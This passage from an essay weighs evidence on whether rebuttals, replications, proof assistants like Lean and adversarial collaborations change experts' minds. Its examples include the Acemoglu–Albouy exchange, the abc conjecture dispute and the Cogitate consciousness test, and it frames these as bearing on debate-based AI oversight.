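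The team also surveyed authors on both sides, and 119 of 209 responded. Critics and original authors differed, sometimes drastically, over how much of the original paper's contribution had survived. They also differed sharply over whether people citing the paper should cite the comment, and the team's own ratings were closer to the critics'. One critic complained that the original authors would not engage with the substance, while one original author complained that the critics had run many analyses, some favourable, and published only the most negative. Ankel-Peters and colleagues, who are economists with no stake in these disputes, admitted that they often found the exchanges confusing. A judge with no training in economics would presumably find them even more confusing.

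Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, ran a similar test on more than 3,000 critical letters in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* family of physics journals. They paired each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal, field and period that had about as many citations when the letter came out, and compared the two papers' citation growth over the next three years. They found no significant difference in four of the five groups of journals. In the fifth, the more specialised physics journals, citations to the criticised papers grew very slightly more, but the evidence for this was weak. The letters also had no clear effect on the later productivity or citations of the criticised papers' lead authors.

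Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that most people who cite a criticised paper don't know about the letter. In the first few years, only about 10% of the papers citing a criticised article in the general journals also cited the letter. The share was about 15% in physics, and both shares later fell. Papers that cited both tended to be close in subject to the criticised paper, as expected if only specialists had noticed the dispute. The researchers had no data on who had read the letters, so they could not test the explanation directly.

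If published rebuttals have little effect because they go unread, these studies are much less discouraging for AI debate than they look. They would not show that rebuttals fail to persuade people who read them, and the debate procedure requires the judge to read both sides.

### What citation counts leave out

Citations are also a poor measure of whether people believe a paper. People cite a paper for its method, because everyone else does, or because it first raised a question. Ankel-Peters and colleagues used a tool that classifies citations by the wording around them to analyse citations of the criticised papers. It labelled 93.8% of the citations as merely mentioning the paper, 4.4% as supporting it and 0.7% as disputing it. This suggests that open disagreement is rare in print, but someone who mentions a paper neutrally could hold almost any opinion of it.

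A field may also drop a weak result without announcing it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues borrow Peterson and Panofsky's distinction between formal and organic self-correction. In formal self-correction, someone repeats a study to check it, finds a fault, and the original is amended or retracted. In organic self-correction, researchers stop using what does not work, and others learn of the problem mostly through unpublished conversations. Ankel-Peters and colleagues have strong evidence against formal self-correction in economics, but much weaker evidence against the organic kind. A few of the criticised papers never attracted many citations, and some of these had drawn a comment within two years of publication, which may have stopped them from catching on. Several heavily cited papers, however, went on gathering citations after comments challenged their main claims.

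Organic correction may be enough for specialists, who hear which results their colleagues no longer trust, but it does little for an outsider, who finds the paper in the journal with no sign of those doubts. The *American Economic Review* began linking to new comments from the original paper's web page after its editor saw an early version of the citation study.

Fields also change because the people in them change, as seems to have happened with philosophers' views on a priori knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Zivin, 2019) as evidence that innovation often follows the deaths of influential scholars who upheld a field's established norms. If a death can open a field to new ideas without adding any arguments or data, then some of the earlier agreement probably came from deference or from control over what others could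 publish. An onlooker who took that agreement as a sign of truth would have given it too much weight.

### Economists judge one dispute

Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, tested whether rebuttal helps people who do read both sides. They showed people both sides of the best-known exchange in the *American Economic Review* sample and asked what they thought. In 2001 Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that good institutions, such as secure property rights, make countries rich. A simple correlation could not prove this, because rich countries can also afford better institutions, so the three economists used death rates among early European settlers. Where many settlers died, few Europeans stayed, and the colonisers set up worse institutions, which tended to last. If settler mortality affects incomes today only through institutions, then income differences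 that track mortality must be due to institutions.

In a 2012 comment, David Albouy criticised the mortality figures. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had no local data for 36 of the 64 countries and had used rates from elsewhere. They had apparently applied figures from western Mali to six other countries, some as far away as Angola and Uganda. When Albouy dropped the 36 countries, allowed for some rates coming from soldiers on campaign or African labourers, and used newer data, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson defended their choices country by country and replied that Albouy's result depended mostly on one extreme case, Gambia. Without it, they said, even the smaller sample gave estimates close to their own.

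In spring 2024, Buchner and colleagues showed 352 experts neutral summaries of the paper, the comment and the reply. Most were economists, and the team had recruited them mainly from people who had cited one of the three papers. The experts then placed themselves on a scale from −10, for full agreement with the original authors, to +10, for full agreement with Albouy. About 38% leaned towards the original authors, 51% leaned towards Albouy and 11% were neutral. Answers were spread across the whole scale and averaged 0.76.

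The judges' accuracy is unknown here because nobody has an independent way to check who is right. But if one side is right about whether the 2001 result holds, at least 38% of these experts leaned the wrong way after hearing from both. This is evidence against judging by argument, since these experts were far better qualified than the judges envisaged for debate-based oversight. Three things weaken that evidence a little. Only about a tenth of the people invited by name took part, and those with doubts about the paper may have been keener to respond. They read short summaries, whereas a judge in a debate could follow a point through several rounds. The question also combined several issues. Almost all respondents agreed that institutions matter for development, so many may have thought that Albouy was right about the data but that the original authors' conclusion was still true.

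After reading the summaries, more of the experts said they had become less convinced by the 2001 paper than more convinced, though the shift was modest. Experts who already knew Albouy's comment well tended to side with him, and those who already knew the reply well tended to side with its authors. Each text may have persuaded its readers, or people may have read the side they already favoured.

Buchner and colleagues explain the deadlock with the "experimenters' regress", an idea from the sociologist Harry Collins. To know whether a result is correct, you have to know whether the researchers used the right method, but when the method is disputed, the obvious way to test it is to see whether it gives the correct result. Albouy and the original authors started from largely the same data and disagreed about what a competent economist should do with it, so another round of letters would probably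 not have helped.

### When critics bring new data

Disputes in psychology have gone differently over the past decade or so, because many of them depended on new experiments. Groups of laboratories repeated well-known studies with far larger samples and published their methods in advance. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs after Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) used these projects to measure belief directly. Before the results were out, 1,096 psychologists read summaries of original studies from a pool of 27 that other teams were about to repeat. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Some also predicted how their confidence would change depending on the replication's result. Between a year and eighteen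 months later, they read summaries of the replication results and gave new estimates.

McDiarmid compared the changes with those of an ideal reasoner who started from each participant's stated beliefs and applied Bayes' rule to the new data. The psychologists' beliefs moved substantially toward the evidence, about as far as they had predicted, but not as far as the ideal reasoner's. McDiarmid found no sign that they became more critical of a replication's methods when its results went against them, or that those with a personal stake in an effect changed their beliefs less. Participants who scored higher on intellectual humility changed their beliefs slightly more.

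The shortfall is hard to interpret because the ideal reasoner takes the replication at face value. A psychologist who had other evidence for the effect, or who already doubted the replication's design, could reasonably change their belief less. The result is still more encouraging than anything in the citation record. Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, psychologists who read about four experiments testing a theory believed it more when more of the experiments supported it, and gave extra weight to close replications of an earlier study.

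People may be more open-minded in an anonymous survey than in their own papers. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) raises this concern and gives some evidence for it. It tracks citations of studies reporting four psychological effects that large replications later failed to find. One was "ego depletion", the idea that exercising self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The classic study had 67 participants and reported a difference of about two standard deviations. The replication used a modified version of the task with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Before the replication, 79% of the papers citing the classic study cited it favourably. Afterwards 77% did, and only about a fifth mentioned the replication. For another effect, in which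 people's facial expressions influence their emotions, favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%.

Whether scientists read the evidence seems to matter at least as much as what kind of evidence it is. The ego depletion replication supplied plenty of new data and the literature hardly reacted, while McDiarmid's participants, who were shown the results, did react. Among those who did read the evidence, the psychologists seem to have changed their views more in response to new data than the economists did in response to argument. This doesn't cleanly show that data changes scientists' minds and argument does not, because the two surveys used different questions in different fields. The economists had also just read a vigorous reply from the other side, whereas the psychologists had read summaries of results. The psychologists might have changed their views less if they had also read a good rebuttal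 of each replication.

Hardwicke and colleagues examined papers that cited both an original study and its failed replication. Of those that still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended it. Across all the papers, the researchers counted 58 counterarguments. Forty-five pointed to a difference in method or circumstances that might explain why the effect had not appeared, 11 cited other studies that had found the effect, and two questioned the replicators' competence. Any of these could be correct, but no two experiments are identical, so a defender who waits for the results can always find a difference to blame. McDiarmid argues that such an objection carries more weight if the critic raised it before knowing the outcome. Comment and reply can't enforce this because the exchange starts only after publication. In adversarial collaboration, rivals design and publish a study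 together, so both sides have a chance to object in advance.

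## The dispute over Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

Written argument should settle disputes more easily in mathematics than in science, because mathematicians don't have to interpret data and a reader can in principle check whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Errors usually do get settled this way. An anonymous mathematician, commenting on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), recalled pointing out perhaps eight to ten mistaken proofs over ten years. Typically the author spent a couple of days thinking the critic had misunderstood, then accepted there was a gap, tried for a couple of months to fix it, and withdrew the claim. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows how unusual the abc dispute is, since that one began in 2012 and is still going.

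### When one correct person convinces the rest

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group reaches the right answer as soon as one member has it. In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, Laughlin and Ellis (1986) found that groups working on mathematical problems behaved much like this. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a problem alone, a group of five in which truth wins has a 67% chance of solving it (1 − 0.8⁵). If the group instead needed three correct members to outvote the others, its chance would be only about 6%.

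Laughlin and Ellis proposed four conditions for a correct answer to be demonstrable in this way:

- The group shares a system of rules, such as arithmetic or logic, that determines what counts as correct.
- There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- Members who don't have the right answer can recognise it when someone shows it to them.
- A member who does have it is able and willing to show the others why it is right, and has time to do so.

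A confident group member might also win over the others without a good argument. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, using short reasoning problems like this one. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people say there is no way to know, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

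Participants read arguments against their own answers, with no indication of how confident anyone was in them. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The least confident were no more likely to switch than the most confident. When people worked in groups, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. This is good evidence that sound arguments can outweigh confidence, but the whole argument in such a puzzle takes two sentences, while a research proof can take hundreds of pages.

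### Mochizuki's papers

The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. In 4 + 9 = 13, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, so d is 78. But in 3 + 125 = 128 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30. The conjecture, as the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, is that for any ε above zero, only finitely many sums have c greater than d^(1+ε). When d = 30 and ε = 0.4, d^(1+ε) is about 117, so 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these exceptions, but it stops being one at ε = 0.5, where d^(1+ε) is about 164.

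In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) at Kyoto University, released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using a new theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The papers were long and full of new terms, and they relied on a large body of his earlier work. According to the interim report of Project LANA (2026), a group trying to check the argument by computer, many outside experts could not tell which points they needed to check. In November 2012 O'Neil argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that this was Mochizuki's job rather than theirs. Mochizuki's colleagues did work to explain the theory, and from 2015 there were international workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford.

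### The contested step

In March 2018 the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then published *Why abc is still a conjecture*, which located a serious flaw in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12.

In rough outline, Mochizuki needs an upper limit on a quantity h, which measures the size of an equation called an elliptic curve. He tries to show that multiplying h by some number N, which is at least 2, increases it by no more than a small margin of error C, so N × h ≤ h + C. Subtracting h from both sides and dividing by N − 1 gives the upper limit h ≤ C/(N − 1).

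Mochizuki makes the strange claim that N times a quantity is about the same as the quantity itself. To support it, he takes two copies of a number system and matches each number x in one with xᴺ in the other. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. If N is 2, for instance, 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 9 × 25 = 225, which is still true, while 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 9 + 25 = 64, which is false. The matching also multiplies sizes by N, because size here is measured by a logarithm. Mochizuki says he has a procedure that relies only on what the two copies share, so it gives the same result from either copy, within a limited margin. Corollary 3.12 uses this procedure to compare the two sizes.

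Scholze and Stix simplified the argument by treating the copies as the same. They drew a diagram of six copies of the number line that the theory uses, with arrows for the conversions between them, and found that two routes through the diagram gave different scales. The scales differ by a factor that is an average of square numbers. For five squares, it is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11. The margin of error would have to absorb this factor, which would make the result useless. In the outline above, this would be like replacing N × h ≤ h + C with N × h ≤ N × h + C, which is true whatever h is. They wrote that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

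Mochizuki replied that his critics had merged objects that the proof has to keep apart. He agreed that the diagram fails if everything happens inside one number system, but said that his proof instead calculates one number in two ways, on the same side of the matching. When the proof was published, he was still answering these critics, whom he called the "redundant copies school", in *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory* (Mochizuki, 2021).

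Others found his insistence on separate copies baffling. In the comments on Woit's 2025 post, the mathematician David Roberts compared it to two people worrying that they must write their names on their own copies of the complex numbers. James Douglas Boyd, who had interviewed Mochizuki at length, compared it to putting the two halves of a faulty line of code on separate computers so that neither shows an error. These comparisons explain why critics are suspicious, but they don't refute Mochizuki, because both rest on the assumption that keeping the copies apart achieves nothing.

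### Publication and a third position

A journal published by Mochizuki's own institute accepted the four papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. The critics still said that the proof had a gap, and his supporters still said that the critics misunderstood the theory. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory.

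The mathematician Kirti Joshi tried to rescue the result with his own theory. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces IV*, Joshi (2024) wrote that his work had "completely dismantled" the objections of Scholze and Stix, and that the conjecture was now proved. But in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) also found a gap in Mochizuki's proof. The proof needs many distinct versions of the same arithmetic, and he said that Mochizuki had no adequate way to produce them. In his view, Scholze and Stix had noticed a real problem but were wrong to think that nobody could solve it.

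According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both rejected Joshi's argument, and the experts Woit asked doubted that Joshi had a proof. This account is second-hand, and Woit hoped that a journal's referees would settle the question. But Joshi's intervention added a third position to the dispute without bringing the two sides any closer.

### Checking the step by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Mathematicians using Lean, the best-known one today, write out their definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof, and Lean checks that each step follows logically. Project LANA set out to do this for the disputed part of IUT. Its five core members include Hoshi, who had argued Mochizuki's side in 2018, and several outside experts on Lean and number theory.

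Project LANA's July 2026 report reduced the dispute to one precise question, without giving a verdict on the proof. There are two ways to convert between two copies of the number line, one that starts directly from the original number system and one that uses Mochizuki's procedure. The proof requires the two conversions to agree for at least one of the choices the procedure allows. The group believes the abc conjecture would follow if they do. It says such agreement is "not manifestly false", but it has no proof of it.

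One of its remarks shows how a step can look complete in prose when it isn't. Mochizuki's argument relies on certain objects being "linked". If this only means that some structure-preserving match between them exists, calling them linked adds no information, because any two objects of that type can be matched. "Linked" needs a more precise definition before Lean can check anything that depends on it.

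Mochizuki has also been writing Lean code. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) says that the logic is simple and that he values Lean mainly for communicating it to people who refuse to believe this. He reports that his group's code already records the logic of the final part of the theory in a "nonnegatable fashion", but that the code is still a skeleton and not ready for release. Project LANA examined code from his side and found that it still contained many "black boxes", pieces taken as given, and did not close the gap. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the black boxes, but this does not help settle the dispute if one of them contains the disputed claim.

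People also disagree about what the group's findings mean. In *Various and Sundry* (2026), Woit wrote that the group had found the gap where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem, and that the journal had therefore published an incomplete proof. The commenter Wolfgang Keller objected that the group explicitly denies that the failure of their diagram refutes Mochizuki's strategy. Woit replied that Scholze and Stix had never claimed to prove that the gap was unfixable. But Scholze had written in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work", and Project LANA does not endorse anything that strong. The best reading is that Scholze and Stix were right that the proof had a gap, but nobody has shown that the gap can't be filled. The online encyclopedia nLab goes too far when it says that they showed the proof was incorrect.

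### Why argument did not settle it

By Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, this dispute should have been a promising case for convergence. Both sides accept ordinary mathematical proof as the standard, the papers are public, and Scholze won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, a few months after his visit to Kyoto. The last condition, that whoever is right can demonstrate it to the other side, most clearly failed. Either Mochizuki is right and has failed to show it to very able people who spent years trying to follow him, or he is wrong and his critics have failed to convince him. It is also doubtful that readers had enough information, since many members of Project LANA think the original paper does not contain a proof that could be formalised.

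The two sides have agreed since 2018 on roughly where they disagree. In the prime-counting game, narrowing the dispute to one claim was enough, because the judge could check for themselves that 15 is not prime. In the abc dispute, the last claim was as hard to check as anything in the proof, and the two sides did not even agree on what it said.

Most number theorists seem to have concluded that the conjecture remains unproved, although the evidence for this is the impressions of people who follow the dispute, not a survey. They reached this view because two respected specialists had identified a particular step for which Mochizuki never gave an argument that outsiders found convincing. Boyd thinks most mathematicians saw how easily a contradiction could be derived from the theory's set-up and took this as a sign to move on. Few can have worked through all four papers, so most presumably trusted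 their colleagues' judgment that Mochizuki had not published a complete proof. That trust looks justified, because a group that included one of his closest colleagues could not reconstruct the missing step, though the conjecture itself could still be true.

### A proof checker compared with a human judge

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, turned to formal proof after referees spent years on his argument but could not certify all of it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A proof checker goes through every step and needs no opponent to find the weak one, whereas a judge in a debate examines the few points that the debaters raise and may be tired or impressed by a reputation.

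People still have to check what the computer has proved. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) examines a proof that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote in Lean. Some of its intermediate results differ from those in the published papers, but the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. A reader who trusts Lean therefore needs to understand only a few lines. However, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about Lean, notes that Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantees. The post recommends extra tests when an AI wrote the code.

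A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would end the main dispute at once, as the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in the comments on Woit's 2025 post. Nobody would need to agree about labels or copies first. But he added that Lean cannot show that someone is bluffing about having a proof. If attempts to formalise the argument fail, Mochizuki can blame the people who tried, or Lean itself. Only a disproof of the conjecture would rule out his claim, and Chow doubted that anyone expects one. A human judge can decide that an unfinished argument probably doesn't work, as Scholze and Stix did, while a proof checker can only fail to verify it.

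As formalizing proofs takes less work, the lack of a formal proof may become stronger evidence against a disputed one. Claude took 11 days to translate the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean code, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). Mathematicians already understood and accepted that proof, whereas nobody has yet written down the missing step in IUT in enough detail for a person or an AI to translate it.

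## Rival scientists who design the test together

Experimental scientists have nothing like a proof checker to settle their disputes, but rivals can at least agree in advance on an experiment and on what each result would mean. Advocates of this method, called adversarial collaboration, want it to replace the exchange of comment and reply, in which authors almost never give up a main claim. Rivals who design a test together seldom give up a main claim either, but the test gives onlookers more evidence for judging the dispute.

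### From rebuttal to joint experiment

In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to experiments he had run about forty years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design an experiment, get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The result would come out as he expected, but within minutes she could plausibly explain how it fitted her theory. He did the same when she tested his theory. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of seeing an unwelcome result.

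His explanation is that the two situations call for different reasoning. Before the experiment, a theorist has to reason forward from the theory, and can't reach the awkward result without adding a complication that is hard to think of. It is easier to accept, for the time being, that the test is fair. Afterwards, the theorist knows the result and can work backwards from it to a slightly altered theory. On this account, people who go back on their agreement sincerely believe that their only mistake was to accept the test.

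Adversarial collaborations try to limit this by putting more on record beforehand. They usually go through these steps:

1. The rivals choose an experiment that both sides accept as a fair test, and each side writes down what it expects to happen.
2. They appoint a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter settles disputes about the design, keeps the records and sometimes analyses the data.
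3. They register the predictions and the planned analysis on a public site before they see any results. This step is a more recent addition.
4. They publish a joint paper whichever side the results favour, and say in it where they still disagree.

An early example is *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), by Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, with Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people who read about a politically active woman often think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error disappears if people estimate how many of 100 such women fit each description. He also thought that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering both groups, as "students and teachers" does, so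 he proposed two clearer wordings. Kahneman expected the error to survive one of them.

Asking for numbers out of 100 did not by itself remove the error under any wording. But when the team dropped the unrelated questions around the important ones, the error disappeared with Hertwig's two wordings. Hertwig and Kahneman published different interpretations of these results. Hertwig could still hold that ambiguous language caused much of the error, and Kahneman could still hold that asking for frequencies does not remove it.

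Kahneman recalled the project as slow and sometimes unpleasant, because both men wanted to win and neither entirely trusted the other. In print, they advised later adversaries to accept at the outset that the first study would be inconclusive, and to let each side propose one more experiment after seeing the results. All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations ended with messy results and wrong predictions on both sides. This disappointed him at first, but he came to think it was a good sign. Theorists choose experiments that are likely to favour their theories, often without noticing, while an adversary pushes for experiments that might contradict them.

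Kahneman had a similar experience with a collaboration that had no experiments. He and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for admiring expert intuition, spent six or seven years on a joint paper about when to trust it. They agreed on three conditions, but at the end Klein still admired experts and laughed at bureaucratic rules that cause stupid mistakes, while Kahneman was still suspicious of experts and laughed at smug ones who turn out to be wrong.

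### What the participants say

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their views. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Ten respondents (about 34%) reported some change of belief, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) said it was complicated.

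No one surveyed said that the results had favoured their opponent. People who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the other side had moved towards them, and five complained that their opponent had not moved enough. If most projects had produced a clear winner, about half the adversaries would have lost, and it would be odd for none of them to say so. Isch and colleagues suggest that clear results may be rare, that the losers may not have recognised them, or that the losers may not have answered the survey.

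The arbiters' accounts suggest that clear results are rare. Three of the 29 respondents had served as arbiters, with no theory of their own at stake. One, who had overseen several projects, had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but did not think the results had warranted it, since they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. The arbiters could see what each team would have done without the other, and thought the teams would often have reached confident and contradictory conclusions.

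The survey's main limit is that nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The respondents had all finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so they were probably more patient than most scientists and had probably found more reasonable opponents. They also described their own changes of mind from memory, whereas a better study would record beliefs before and after the collaboration.

Even so, the respondents preferred the method to the usual exchange of papers. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, though nine of them only in particular circumstances, and nobody rated the work below their usual standard. One scholar found article, comment and reply "much more confrontational, much less constructive". Another admitted that an analytical decision by their team had partly caused the contradiction between the two sides' results. A critic who has to agree on the analysis in advance is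 more likely to notice such a decision, though comment and reply could also have exposed it.

### Smaller claims that all sides accept

A recent project in political psychology shows that the method can be useful even when no camp wins. Three camps disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals, the two are about equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought the camps together. The team listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity and removed any that a member thought flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

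The team then tested statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs balanced between left and right. For example, they paired the claim that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents with the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. A researcher outside the three camps analysed the data. Among 6,181 participants in two studies, conservatives changed their beliefs less than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51% of the time. Extremism was also weakly, and less consistently, associated with rigidity.

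None of the camps had to give up its view, partly because they had chosen not to set in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. But Bowes and colleagues jointly concluded that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and this kind of rigidity are probably unwarranted. That conclusion is informative to outsiders because the people who signed it include researchers who had published evidence for each of the three views. It applies only to the one measure they all accepted, and the link could be stronger on some of the 43 measures they discarded.

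A longer collaboration has studied working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind while doing something. The researchers disagree about whether remembering and carrying out a task draw on the same limited supply of attention. According to the lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, the organisers invited Nelson Cowan because his theory differed from those already represented. His theory predicted that people would do worse on two tasks at once because they would have to divide their attention. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four of the joint experiments.

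Looking back in *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (2020), Cowan and his collaborators argued that such a project will not usually lead senior researchers to abandon their theories, but does make those theories more alike, because they all have to explain the same growing body of results. This convergence is slow, and the people reporting it are the ones who converged. Still, there is more reason to think it tracks the truth than convergence through discussion alone, because it results from data that all sides accept as valid.

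### The Cogitate experiment

Research on consciousness needed joint tests. Mudrik (2025) cites evidence that one could predict from a study's methods alone which theory of consciousness it would support. The Templeton World Charity Foundation set up five adversarial collaborations in the field, and Kahneman put their total cost at $20 million. The first was Cogitate, which tested two leading theories.

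Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. This broadcast begins with a sudden surge of activity called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents think the network with the most phi is probably towards the back of the brain.

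Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the test's design before the results came out, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, who originated IIT, were among the co-authors. The proponents agreed to the predictions, the criteria for passing and the interpretation of each outcome. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data. For two of the three recording methods, they used a third of the data to refine the analysis and kept the rest for the real test.

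Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The team scanned 120 of the 256 participants with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls. All the participants watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes appear one at a time for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few particular targets.

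| Question | IIT prediction | GNWT prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | Mostly at the back; adding prefrontal activity tells an observer nothing more | Also in the prefrontal cortex | The kind of image showed up in both places, but its orientation was clear only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted; the prefrontal cortex responded when images appeared but not when they disappeared |
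| Which areas work together? | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout | Visual areas synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex | The registered measure supported neither; another measure gave GNWT some support |

To find out where the content was, the researchers trained a program to guess from brain activity what a participant was looking at. It could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50% by chance. It could also tell which of three ways a face was pointing about 95% of the time using electrodes at the back, but not using prefrontal electrodes or functional MRI. Using prefrontal MEG data, it was right 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance, and the signal may have leaked from elsewhere. This is awkward for GNWT, because the participants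 could surely see which way a face was pointing.

The missing response when the image disappeared was a worse problem. Many prefrontal electrodes picked up strong activity when an image appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pattern of activity both when it appeared and when it disappeared. The analysis could detect this pattern, because it found it in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

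IIT narrowly passed the test of lasting activity. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was shown, and information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second. IIT failed the test of lasting synchrony, which was the most direct challenge to it under the registered criteria. This failure matters more than a count of passes and failures suggests because, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, several other theories also predict that conscious content is at the back of the brain, whereas the prediction about synchrony is more distinctive of IIT.

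Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) go further in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, arguing that such an experiment counts against a class of predictions more than against a theory, because rival theories often predict the same thing. An onlooker therefore learns more from Cogitate about what happens in the brain than about which theory is right. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

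### How each side explained its failures

Kahneman, who advised the project, had predicted that the adversaries would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He was partly right. Both sides admitted that some predictions had failed, but both found reasons why the failures mattered little.

In their part of the discussion published with the *Nature* paper, the IIT proponents said the results supported their general claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. They thought the missing synchrony could well be due to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They objected that the final analysis included electrodes the registered plan would have excluded. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

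The complaint about coverage is fair, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The other two points are weaker. A stricter choice of electrodes gave similar results. The researchers did find synchrony at lower frequencies, but it was mostly a by-product of the brain's first response to the image. It lasted less than three quarters of a second, and under IIT it should last as long as the experience.

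GNWT's proponents stress in their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, that ignition did follow the appearance of an image, however long the image stayed. They place it in a predicted window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is wider than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds given in the *Nature* paper. In a lecture the following February, *La "distillation" des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction of the theory.

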